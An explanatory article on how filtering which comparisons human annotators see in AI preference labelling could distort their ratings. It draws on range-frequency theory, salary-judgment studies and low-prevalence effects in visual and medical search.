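# How filtering the comparisons humans see distorts their judgments of AI outputs

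## How do people judge AI outputs, and which comparisons are kept from them?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. A person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one, and a second program learns from many thousands of these picks what people tend to prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it still takes a large workforce. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that "thousands and thousands" of contractors help OpenAI improve its models. Human time costs money, so developers also use language models to do some of the judging. Often the models judge the easy items and people judge the doubtful ones. Research on ratings, visual search and medical screening suggests that people may judge the doubtful items differently when they no longer see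 the easy ones.

One of these contractors might compare answers to medical questions. For months her queue holds every kind of pair. Some set a sound answer beside a dangerous one, some contain two nearly identical paragraphs, and most fall in between. Then her employer has a language model label the pairs it is sure about and send her only the rest. Her instructions and rating scale don't change, but a pair that used to look close beside the lopsided ones may now be among the least close she sees all day. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) states this arrangement as a design rule for an AI judge: "Experts should label only where it is least sure."

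### Choices, ties and ratings

The contractor's basic task is pairwise comparison, judging which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. Lambert writes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this works well because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, also has a button for a tie. Many developers also ask how much better the preferred output is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an early Anthropic scale had eight points and no midpoint, so the judge had to favor one output. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that ties are uncommon in human preference datasets because they seem to carry no useful information.

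Judges could not declare a tie in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a large open dataset of 40,476 comparisons from NVIDIA. They could rate either response "much better", "better" or "slightly better" than the other, or choose "Neither response is valid". Three to five people judged each pair, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed best, averaged them and rounded the result. When some judges slightly preferred A and others slightly preferred B, the average could round to zero, a tie that no judge had given. Wang and colleagues published these pairs but left them out when they trained their reward models. A filter that sends people only close pairs would presumably produce many such ties.

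Instead of comparing two outputs, a judge can give one output an absolute rating, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a thumb up or down. Developers mostly train on comparisons and keep such scores as extra information. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, decided against absolute scores for their 40 million preference pairs because they thought it impractical to hold human and AI annotators to a shared standard. Rating how strongly one output is preferred over another has some of the same trouble, because even with both outputs in view, each judge has to decide where "slightly better" ends and "better" begins.

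### From choices to scores

A reward model is a program that learns from these judgments to give any output a score, and developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1+exp(−(rA−rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two outputs. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 of 100 judgments should favour A. A difference of 0.2 gives 0.55, little better than a coin toss, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73.

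Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit people's choices. The reward model starts with some scores, predicts each choice, and receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the output the judge picked. If it gave A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 when the judge picks A and 1.31 when the judge picks B, and training changes the scores more in the second case. Developers usually discard the strength rating at this point and keep only which output the judge picked, so the model has to infer the size of a gap between outputs from how consistently people choose across similar pairs. Meta included the strength rating in the penalty for Llama 2, as a margin by which the winning output's score had to exceed the other's, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk.

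The formula also explains the case for showing people mostly close pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one judgment gives about a score difference is p(1−p), where p is the probability that A wins. This is 0.25 when the outputs are evenly matched and 0.045 when their scores differ by 3, so a judgment on the even pair gives five to six times as much information. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) use a related idea to choose pairs. They estimate each pair's score difference along with a margin of error. Older methods query the pairs with the widest margins. Zhao and Jun argue that a pair whose margin lies entirely on one side of zero can be skipped, however wide the margin, because the winner is already known. They instead query pairs whose margin includes zero, even if it is narrow. On real preference datasets and synthetic data,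 their rule was more label-efficient than existing methods. It assumes that the chance of picking A depends only on the two outputs on the screen, and not on the pairs the judge saw earlier.

### Two ways of choosing what people see

A triage filter is an automatic rule that decides which items people see and which are labelled without them. The simplest kind uses the AI's own confidence. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way of combining human and AI labels, and *AURA* (2026) similarly directs human checks of AI judges towards uncertain comparisons. The largest companies' use of this method is not public, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

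A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Lail asked a language model to predict the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from descriptions that ranged from useless to very informative. With useless descriptions, the model's predictions were far off, but its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100. With the best descriptions, its predictions were almost exactly right, but its stated confidence was 15. A filter that sent people the low-confidence cases would have sent them the dice the model had already got right. This was one model on an artificial task, but the same model's confidence also did not track its errors on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. So the pairs on which an AI reports low confidence may not be the ones a person would find close.

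Some methods don't use stated confidence. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for the AI's labelling mistakes with a reward model. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, first labels every pair. The team trains the reward model on those labels and uses it to score the outputs in the same pairs. For each pair, they subtract the rejected output's score from the chosen output's score, then sort all pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the reward model found features in the chosen output that GPT-4o had repeatedly favoured, so the label is usually right. A negative gap means that the label conflicts with the pattern in GPT-4o's other labels, so it is probably wrong.

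The sorted gaps form a curve with two sharp bends. Xu and colleagues trust GPT-4o's labels before the upper bend, the "elbow". Past the lower bend, the "knee", errors are common, and people label some of the pairs. The team takes the gap at the elbow, reverses its sign, and automatically flips the label of any pair below that value, because such pairs are very likely to be mislabelled. Human labelling starts at that value. Pairs between the elbow and the knee get no human labels, because the AI's accuracy there is probably just above 50% and the team considers human effort on them inefficient. A filter for close pairs, by contrast, would tend to target these pairs. The corrected pairs, each repeated four times, join the trusted ones to train the next reward model, and the cycle repeats.

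On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, the share of test pairs on which the model matched the human preference rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with 6% of the human labels that full annotation would need. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. But Xu and colleagues took the human labels for the selected pairs from the existing datasets instead of collecting new judgments. They had first reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR because these conflicted with the predictions of a reward model trained on all the human labels. The 6–7% also measures the number of labels rather than the time spent on them, and hard pairs may well take longer to judge than average ones.

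*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes HyPER, a router that looks for the mix of human and AI labels that yields the best reward model, rather than for wrong labels. It starts from MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons that each have both a human label and a GPT-4 label, so a mix takes some labels from one source and the rest from the other. According to Miranda's shorter account, *Hybrid preferences* (2024), the team describes each mix by counting how many of its human-labelled instances have certain features, such as a long prompt or two very similar outputs. They train a reward model on the mix and test it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. From a set of these results, they fit a quadratic regression that predicts the test score from the counts. They can then simulate many more mixes without training a reward model on each, and pick the one with the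 highest predicted score.

With about 37% human labels, the chosen mix beat the all-human version of MultiPref. Across experiments, the mixes did 7–13% better on RewardBench than human or AI labels alone. RewardBench is an unreliable measure, since Liu and colleagues found that higher scores on it often failed to carry over to newer tests. On other benchmarks the gain was 2–3%. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple cases may not need a person and that the most complex ones may be just as hard for people as for the AI. The router would send human judges fewer of the simplest and most complex cases, and the similarity of the two outputs would be only one of several factors in what they saw.

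### Three filters

Neither method fits neatly into a type, but evidence from other kinds of judging is relevant to three simpler filters. The first keeps only close pairs, as Zhao and Jun's rule tends to do. The second keeps only outputs that software has flagged as suspect. RLTHF is similar, but it uses suspect labels instead of suspect outputs. The third removes obvious violations before annotators compare any responses. Wang and colleagues did this, partly by automatic means, when they removed tasks with profanity, illegal content or personal information.

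The filters affect different properties of what a judge sees: the range between the extremes, an item's rank among the others, and the prevalence, or share of items in the category of interest. In an invented example, 100 pairs have quality gaps spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the first filter keeps only the pairs with gaps up to 2. In another, 20 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, 15 of them blatantly. A flagging program picks out 90 outputs, 18 of them harmful. A cleaning program, used on its own, deletes the 15 blatantly harmful ones.

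| Filter | Range | Ranks | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only close pairs | Gaps run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 10 | A gap of 1.8 moves from the smallest fifth to the largest fifth | Pairs with a gap above 2 fall from 80% to none |
| Keep only flagged outputs | Most of the clearly harmless end disappears | A borderline output moves from among the worst towards the middle | Harmful outputs rise from 2% to 20% |
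| Remove obvious violations | The blatantly harmful end disappears | A borderline output becomes one of the worst in view | Harmful outputs fall from 2% to 0.5% |

Two safety filters that sound alike can therefore change prevalence in opposite directions. If a developer runs both in sequence, prevalence could end up above or below the original 2%.

### Changed items or changed judgments

Suppose the contractor used to judge 100 pairs a day, 50 lopsided and 50 close. She called 40 of the lopsided pairs and 5 of the close ones "much better", or 45% overall. Then the filter removes the lopsided pairs. If she judges the close pairs as before, she will use "much better" for 5 pairs out of 50, or 10%. She will seem far more hesitant, though she has not changed her mind about any pair. This is a selection effect, since her labels differ only because she is judging a different set of pairs.

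Suppose instead that, because she sees only close pairs, she starts using "much better" for smaller differences and applies it to 12 of the same 50. This is a context effect, a change in how she judges an item caused by the other items she has seen. Her overall share of "much better" ratings still drops from 45% to 24%. A manager who watched only the totals would conclude that she had become more cautious, even though she now calls more of these pairs "much better". To detect the change, the manager would have to compare her judgments of the same pairs with and without the filter.

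The same puzzle arises in real data. In the NVIDIA dataset, Scale AI's annotators mostly called one response "better", while annotators at another company, Translated, mostly rated pairs at or near a tie. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger verdicts (a vendor could do this through instructions or through gold items, which have known answers and are used to score annotators). Alternatively, Translated's prompts may have been easier, so the responses actually differed less. The published totals are consistent with either explanation. The RLTHF and HyPER experiments cannot test for context effects, because people labelled the pairs before any router selected them.

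A person who checks AI outputs for harm can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful output that the judge lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that the judge marks as harmful. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 outputs, 20 of them harmful, and marks 14 of the harmful ones and 8 of the harmless ones. She has made 6 misses and 8 false alarms. The next week, on a similar batch, she adopts a stricter criterion, meaning that she requires more evidence before she marks an output, and she makes 10 misses and 3 false alarms. Her sensitivity, which in signal detection theory is how well she can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones regardless of her criterion, has barely changed. It is usually measured by d′, the difference between the rate of correct detections and the rate of false alarms after both are converted to standard normal units, and her d′ is about 1.8 in both weeks. Medical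 studies use "sensitivity" to mean the share of diseased cases that a reader finds, and by that measure hers fell from 70% to 50%.

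## Why does a rating depend on what else the judge has seen?

The other pairs in the contractor's queue are a likely source of her standard for "much better". Psychologists have studied this kind of influence since the 1940s, mostly with simple items such as weights, squares and numbers so that they could control what each person saw.

The effect can be strong enough to produce nonsense. Birnbaum and Rouvere recall in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (2023) that when one group of people rated how big 9 is and another group rated 221, 9 was rated bigger. People who rated both numbers did not make this mistake. Presumably the separate groups compared 9 with other single digits, where it is the largest, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, where it is near the bottom.

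### Range and rank

In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that a rating is a compromise between two ways of placing an item among the others. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes this range-frequency theory as a weighted average:

J = wR + (1−w)F

J is the judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the range value, the item's position between the two extremes:

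R = (s − min)/(max − min)

Here s is the item's size as the judge perceives it, and min and max are the smallest and largest items in the context. F is the frequency value, the item's place in the ranking:

F = (rank − 1)/(N − 1)

Items are ranked from smallest (rank 1) to largest (rank N), and tied items share the average of their ranks. The weight w sets how much the range counts. Birnbaum and Rouvere cite a review in which w was typically near 0.5, and another analysis in which most people used both range and rank while a few relied on only one.

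The simplest version of the theory converts J to a rating by spreading J's range over the available labels. On a scale from 1 to 7, the predicted rating is 1 + 6J, so a J of 0.5 gives a 4. With three labels, such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better", each would cover a third of J's range. This assumes that the judge treats the labels as evenly spaced and uses the whole scale.

The range part describes how a judge with seven buttons and no other guidance might well give the lowest to the smallest item and the highest to the largest, and divide what lies between into equal steps. The rank part comes from a tendency to use all the labels about equally often. A judge who does this conveys as much about how the pairs differ as the scale allows, far more than one who calls nearly every pair "slightly better". Birnbaum later allowed for judges who aim at some other spread, such as a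 teacher who wants to give fewer As than Bs. Levari has since used range-frequency theory to explain why people widen a category when its examples become rare.

### One clear pair among close ones

Suppose the contractor rates a pair whose quality gap is 3, and w is 0.5. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the formula.

| Gaps in her queue | R | F | J | Label, if each covers a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
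| 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | "slightly better" |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 | "much better" |
| The same nine, plus one gap of 10 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.51 | "better" |

In the first queue, the pair lies three tenths of the way up by both measures. After a filter leaves only close pairs, the same gap lies three quarters of the way up the range. It ties with one other pair, and only one pair ranks higher. J therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.78.

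Adding a single clear pair brings J about halfway back. The range part recovers completely because it depends only on the two extremes, and one pair is enough to move an extreme. The rank part hardly moves because the clear pair counts as only one more item above the gap of 3. To bring F back to 0.30, the developer would have to add 14 clear pairs to the nine close ones, which would undo most of the saving from the filter. If the theory holds for this kind of work, an occasional clear pair would correct part of the shift, but correcting the rest would take many more.

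None of this would show in the average rating. The ranks in any set of items spread evenly from 0 to 1, so F always averages 0.5. R averages 0.5 whenever the average item lies midway between the extremes. This is true of the first two queues, so the average J is 0.5 in each, although the average gap falls from 5 to 2. The added clear pair would lower the average J to 0.39, because nine of the ten pairs would then be in the bottom half of the range.

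### Does the formula fit real ratings?

Parducci tested the prediction about averages with a card game. On each trial, a participant turned over one of three cards, won the sum on it and rated how satisfying the win was from 1 to 7. The three cards in a trial all had the same sum, so the choice made no difference. In one condition, the wins ran from 1 to 21 cents and most were near the top of that range. In the other, they ran from 7 to 27 cents and most were near the bottom. Everyone won 14 cents per trial on average, but the average rating was 4.5 in the first condition and 3.4 in the second. With w at 0.5, the theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5. None of the 30 people in the second condition averaged as high as 4.5.

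Parducci also calculates the effect of replacing half of the 21-cent wins in the first condition with 30-cent wins. Participants would earn more, but their predicted average enjoyment would fall from 4.5 to 4.0, because every smaller win would lie lower in the range.

The same pattern appears in ten comparisons that Parducci gathered from published experiments on money, the sizes of squares, numbers of dots, sweetness, numerals and facial expressions. In all ten, crowding the items towards the top of the range raised the average rating by 6 to 28% of the scale and lowered the rating of an item in the middle of the range by 11 to 42% of the scale.

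These experiments mostly used short scales. Parducci found that the distribution has less effect when the scale has more categories, and more effect when there are more distinct items. With five distinct items and a 100-point scale, the effect was small. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, used more items. They asked each student to rate the darkness of 11 dot patterns on a sheet. Six patterns, with 12 to 90 dots, appeared on every sheet. The other five had 14 to 23 dots on some sheets and 47 to 77 on others. The context effect remained large even on the 100-point scale. A queue of AI outputs contains thousands of distinct pairs, and its strength scale usually has fewer than ten labels. If Parducci's finding carries over, both features would tend to make the effect strong, and a finer scale would reduce it but might not remove it.

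Mellers and Birnbaum asked other groups of students to estimate how many times darker each pattern was than a standard pattern, with the standard set at 100. Some instructions gave sample answers up to 300 and others up to 900, and students who read the larger samples gave much larger estimates. So the examples in a labelling guide may also become part of the context. If a guide illustrates "much better" with a dangerous answer beside a sound one, judges might be less likely to use that label than if the example were milder.

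### Rival explanations

Other theories also predict that the gap in the contractor's pair will look bigger after the filter. The oldest is Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, from 1947. Helson proposed that people judge each new item by how far it is above or below a weighted average of everything relevant they have seen, including items from before the task. A gap of 3 is below the average gap in the unfiltered queue but above the average in the filtered one, so its rating should rise.

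A simpler explanation is that the judge contrasts each item with the one before it. A pair looks closer after a lopsided pair and more lopsided after a close one. If the judge effectively subtracts some fraction of the gap between the last two outputs from the gap between the current two, then over many pairs in random order she subtracts, on average, that fraction of the average gap. This gives the same average ratings as Helson's theory, but the contrast fades as soon as a new item arrives, while the effect of an average or a ranking can last as long as the judge remembers the items.

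In decision by sampling, which Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed in 2006, judgments depend only on rank, not range, so w in Parducci's formula would be 0. According to this theory, people recall a sample of comparable items and register only whether each is larger or smaller than the item in front of them. The theories therefore make different predictions about how much an occasional clear pair would help. If only rank matters, adding one pair with a gap of 10 lowers J from 0.81 to 0.72, and the contractor would still call the gap of 3 "much better".

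To separate the theories, an experimenter has to change the ranks without moving the extremes or the average much, and then change the extremes without changing the ranks. Birnbaum did some of this in 1974, when he asked people to judge the size of numbers drawn from nine distributions. The ratings depended heavily on the distribution, in a way that fitted range-frequency theory and contradicted Helson's. A single underlying scale of how large the numbers seemed could account for the ratings from all nine distributions, and it agreed with a scale that he and a colleague later derived from judgments of the differences and ratios between numbers. The distribution apparently changed the rating people gave a number, but not how large the number seemed to them.

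Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, found much the same with a task closer to grading AI outputs. They asked 160 students to rate imaginary classmates on a nine-point scale, usually from scores on two exams. Every two-exam condition included the same 40 combinations of scores, plus 120 other classmates who made the class mostly weak or mostly strong. The shared classmates got higher ratings in the weak class, as nearly any theory would predict. But the context also changed how much a given difference in exam scores affected the ratings. It mattered more among poor performers in the weak class and more among good performers in the strong class.

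Range-frequency theory predicts this reversal because F rises fastest where the items are crowded. A theory like Helson's, in which context only shifts or stretches the whole scale, cannot predict it. When Mellers and Birnbaum estimated the impressions behind the ratings, these were nearly identical in the two classes, so the class had changed how students turned an impression into a number. Their earlier dot experiments also support this, since spacing did not change which pairs of patterns people saw as more different. The contractor may likewise see a gap just as she did before the filter but label it differently.

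### The dispute over salaries

The most recent debate over these theories is about pay. In 2008 Brown and colleagues concluded that people's satisfaction with their salary depends largely on its rank among their colleagues' salaries. Putnam-Farr and Morewedge disagreed in 2021. In their ensemble theory, people compare their salary with the group's average and with either the highest salary, if they earn more than the average, or the lowest, if they earn less. Rank plays no part in this theory, and one of their studies found no significant effect of rank. Wort and colleagues replied in 2022 with a compromise, suggesting that people might infer a bell curve from the average and the extremes and then judge a salary by its rank in that curve.

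Birnbaum and Rouvere thought the 2021 studies were poorly suited to detecting an effect of rank, so they designed two experiments to detect it better. In the first, 325 volunteers from Reddit and Twitter imagined finding a list of what 22 equally qualified colleagues earned, and rated how happy they would be with each salary from 1 to 7. The list had two versions. Both ran from $40,000 to $52,000 and shared seven salaries, but the other 15 were concentrated in different parts of the range.

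A salary of $46,000 was ninth from the bottom on one list and fourteenth on the other. Range-frequency theory predicts a rating of about 3.6 on the first list and 4.4 on the second. The average salary on the second list was about $700 higher, so anyone who judged by the average should have been no happier with $46,000 there, and possibly less happy. But people rated it significantly higher on the second list. The two curves of ratings crossed twice, near $44,000 and $48,000, as range-frequency theory predicts. Comparison with an average cannot produce two crossings, and neither can the ensemble theory or an inferred bell curve.

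In the second experiment, Birnbaum and Rouvere gave 607 people, mostly students, lists of 19 salaries. Thirteen salaries between $42,000 and $50,000 kept the same ranks on every list, while the lowest salary was either $26,000 or $40,000 and the highest either $52,000 or $70,000. People were happiest with the shared salaries when both extremes were low and least happy when both were high, though the ratings would not have changed if only rank mattered. Ratings also rose most steeply with salary on the list with the narrowest range. Raising the top salary lowered ratings even for salaries below the average, which the ensemble theory rules out.

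| Theory | What the judge compares an item with | Ranks change, extremes fixed | Extremes change, ranks fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation level | An average of everything seen | Fails | Predicts the shift, but not the change in slope |
| Ensemble | The average and one extreme | Fails | Fits in part |
| Inferred distribution | A bell curve based on the average and extremes | Fails | Fits roughly |
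| Decision by sampling | Other items, by rank alone | Fits | Fails in its original form |
| Range-frequency | The extremes and the ranking | Fits | Fits |

Birnbaum is not neutral, since he names Parducci as his thesis supervisor in *Brief Vita*. He and Rouvere also had to write the formula for the ensemble theory themselves, because Putnam-Farr and Morewedge had stated it only in words. Some newer versions of decision by sampling allow for range effects, but Birnbaum and Rouvere point out that these versions do not specify what happens when an experimenter moves the extremes.

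A more serious problem is that the main analysis left out many people. In the first experiment, it excluded 104 of the 325 participants for giving unusual answers. More than half of these gave every salary the same rating, and others preferred a middling salary to the highest. The exclusions were also uneven, with 64 people from one list and 40 from the other. Uneven losses can make the two groups differ despite random assignment. Still, it is hard to see how they would make the curves cross twice, and in the predicted places. The direction of the effects is more certain than their size. In both experiments the average ratings covered less of the scale than the formula predicts, and in the second the gaps between the lists were also smaller than predicted. So the contractor's shift from 0.30 to 0.78 is probably an upper estimate.

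### What the judge brings along

One reason for the smaller effects is that people also judge by what they already know. In a 1963 study, ten-year-olds put middle age at 36 on average, college students at 41, and people in their seventies at about 49. Similarly, Birnbaum and Rouvere found that full-time workers who earned more than $52,000 gave the listed salaries lower ratings than those who earned less. Some people with unusual answers rated every salary 1 and remarked that nobody could live on so little, while some who rated every salary 7 found the same sums unbelievably high. The salaries these people already knew about seem to have affected their ratings more than the list did.

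Birnbaum and Rouvere treat the effective context as a blend of the items in the task and those the person already had in mind. They used the formula in reverse to estimate the extremes of that context from people's ratings. The estimated salary that would get the top rating was about $58,000 for people who earned less than $40,000, and about $69,000 for those who earned $85,000 or more. Both figures lie outside the range on the lists, so they depend on the shape Birnbaum and Rouvere assumed for the blend. How quickly new items displace old ones is still unclear.

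This suggests that the same filter could affect members of a labelling team differently. Suppose the contractor still remembers pairs with a gap of 10 from before the filter, but ranks each new pair only against the recent close ones. Her R for the gap of 3 stays at 0.30 while F rises to 0.81, so J is 0.56 and she calls the pair "better". A colleague who joined after the filter and has seen only close pairs has a J of 0.78 for the same gap and calls the pair "much better". Their manager might attribute this difference to skill or temperament. The difference could shrink as the contractor forgets the old pairs.

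Most of the evidence comes from separate groups, each judging in its own context, while the contractor moves from one context to another. Experimenters often prefer separate groups because the contexts might blend and cancel out if one person judged in several. In a later study of salary satisfaction by Birnbaum and Rouvere, the same people judged in more than one context, which is closer to the contractor's situation.

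### Telling close items apart

Besides changing which label a gap receives, the filter may also change how reliably the judge distinguishes one gap from another. In the unfiltered queue of the worked example, gaps of 2 and 3 have J values of 0.20 and 0.30, a difference of 0.10. In the filtered queue, the values are 0.50 and 0.78, a difference of 0.28. If the judge is equally uncertain in both queues about where an item falls on this internal scale, she should confuse the two gaps less often in the filtered queue.

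*How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* describes the equivalent effect in average ratings. When a set contains many small values and few large ones, people spread out their ratings of the small values more than their ratings of the large ones. That alone does not prove they can tell the small values apart more reliably, because their ratings might also have become more erratic.

An extension of range-frequency theory to two-category scales addresses reliability by assuming that the judge has a typical example in mind for each category, such as "small" and "large", and compares each new item with both. The judge makes this comparison on the J scale, so two items are more likely to end up in different categories when they are further apart on that scale. In an experiment with squares of different sizes, people told the same squares apart better when the range was narrower, and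 also when more squares fell in their part of the range. In signal detection terms, context changed people's sensitivity as well as their criterion.

Range-frequency theory offers one possible explanation, but a narrow range may also be easier to remember, which would make judgments steadier even if rank had no influence. In either case, a narrow queue could plausibly help the contractor separate small gaps from slightly larger ones. An occasional clear pair would remove only part of this benefit. With one gap of 10 in the queue, the gaps of 2 and 3 are still 0.19 apart, nearly twice as far as in the unfiltered queue.

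The squares experiment measured how well people sort single items by size. The closest equivalent in the contractor's work is the strength rating, where she sorts gaps into "slightly better" and "much better". Picking the better answer is a different task, since she can do it without deciding how large the gap is. Even for strength ratings, finer distinctions would have a drawback, because a "much better" from the filtered queue would mean a smaller gap than one from the month before.

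## Why do inspectors miss faults that are rare?

The contractor may have to check single outputs for harm as well as compare answers, and a filter changes how often she finds any. In the earlier example, flagging raised the share of harmful outputs from 2% to 20%, and cleaning lowered it to 0.5%. Airport screeners and radiologists also search for things that are almost never there, and psychologists have measured how this rarity affects their accuracy.

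In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping, semitransparent objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017). When Wolfe's group switched to simulated X-rays of luggage in 2007, volunteers missed 20% of targets when half the images contained one and 46% when only 2% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

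Most of the evidence comes from volunteers because the experiments need so many trials. Even 2,000 trials at 2% prevalence contain only 40 targets. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that a radiologist may read thousands of cases in a year, but not that many in an afternoon.

### A stricter criterion

Much of the effect seems to come from inspectors adopting a stricter criterion, as the reviewer did in her second week. Signal detection theory explains why she might do so when harmful outputs become rarer.

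Suppose that each output leaves her with an impression of how harmful it is. Her impressions of harmless outputs form one bell curve and her impressions of harmful ones another, each with a standard deviation of 1, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks. She marks an output as harmful when her impression exceeds a cutoff, which lies a distance c above the midpoint between the peaks. A harmful output is exp(d′c) times as likely as a harmless one to produce an impression exactly at the cutoff. But if harmful outputs have prevalence p, there are (1−p)/p harmless outputs for every harmful one. A judge who wants to make as few errors as possible, and minds a miss no more than a false alarm, puts the cutoff where these two ratios are equal:

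c = ln((1−p)/p)/d′

She then misses a share Φ(c − d′/2) of the harmful outputs and wrongly marks a share Φ(−c − d′/2) of the harmless ones, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d′ at 2, the formulas give these results:

| Prevalence | c | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 20% (after flagging) | 0.69 | 38% | 4.5% |
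| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% (unfiltered) | 1.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% (after cleaning) | 2.65 | 95% | 0.01% |

The judge is equally good at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones in every row (d′ is constant). In practice, cleaning would probably also lower d′, because the harmful outputs that remain are the subtle ones. This selection effect would raise the miss rate further.

At 10% prevalence, 1,000 outputs include 100 harmful ones. If the judge kept her cutoff at 0, she would miss 16 of them and wrongly mark 143 harmless outputs as harmful, for a total of 159 errors. With the stricter cutoff, she misses 54 and wrongly marks 16, for a total of 70. The stricter cutoff reduces her total errors by more than half but more than triples the number of harmful outputs she misses.

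This is reasonable if only the number of errors matters. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) compare it to doubting that one has just seen a flying saucer. But a developer who asks people to look for dangerous medical advice probably minds a miss far more than a false alarm. To account for this, we multiply (1−p)/p by how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad, this exactly cancels the nine harmless outputs for every harmful one, and the best cutoff returns to 0. The judge should then accept 143 false alarms to miss only 16 harmful outputs instead of 54.

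*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but that prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

Real searchers shift their criterion much as the theory predicts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. On average, people's criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, a very large effect by the standards of psychology. Sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. The criterion shifted more when the gap in prevalence was wider, and also when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without such feedback, the shift can reverse in some sorting tasks.

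The average of 1.8 may be too high. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

### Giving up sooner

A searcher can also miss a target by never looking at it. After many pictures without a target, people tend to answer "no" sooner. Kunar and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which most misses of rare targets happened because people stopped searching before they looked at the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the same tendency with baggage X-rays, where searchers look at fewer objects per picture as targets become rarer.

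A simple explanation is that people repeat one answer so often that they become fast and careless with it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested this with a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target, so people kept answering "yes". If repetition caused the errors, people should have become faster at saying "yes", but they did not. They took much longer to say "no" and raised more false alarms. Their criterion had moved the other way, towards reporting a target on less evidence.

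In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert made prevalence rise and fall in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. People's criterion and the time they took to say "no" followed the wave, but their d′ and the time they took to say "yes" did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence separately affects how much evidence searchers need before calling an object a target and how long they keep looking. The study was small, with two dozen participants according to Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*, but it helps explain why slowing people down works poorly. The effect persisted when experimenters warned people who answered too fast, and when they made everyone wait before answering.

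The participants in these experiments weren't reading text, but a long AI answer seems to allow both kinds of miss. After a week of harmless outputs, the contractor might read a doubtful sentence about drug doses and let it pass, or skim the last paragraphs and never notice it. A reminder to mark anything doubtful could help in the first case but would do little in the second, because she hasn't read the sentence.

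### Hasty answers

Another possibility is that people see the target and press the wrong key. Someone who has answered "no" hundreds of times may do so again just as they notice the target. In the 2007 paper *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff gave ten of 20 volunteers a key for reversing their answer to the previous picture. Everyone searched for tools among photographs of toys, birds, clothing and food, in 1,400 trials split between three levels of prevalence. Fleck and Mitroff told them to treat the task like airport security and not to answer "no" automatically.

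| Prevalence | Misses without the key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The warning evidently did not prevent the effect in people who had no correction key. Those who had the key caught many of their own misses, and the remaining differences between prevalence levels were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had usually noticed the rare targets and that most of their errors were in how they responded. But the miss rate still more than doubled, from 4% to 10%, and ten people are too few to rule out an effect of that size. Kunar and colleagues list three later studies in which a correction key also reduced misses but did not remove the low-prevalence effect.

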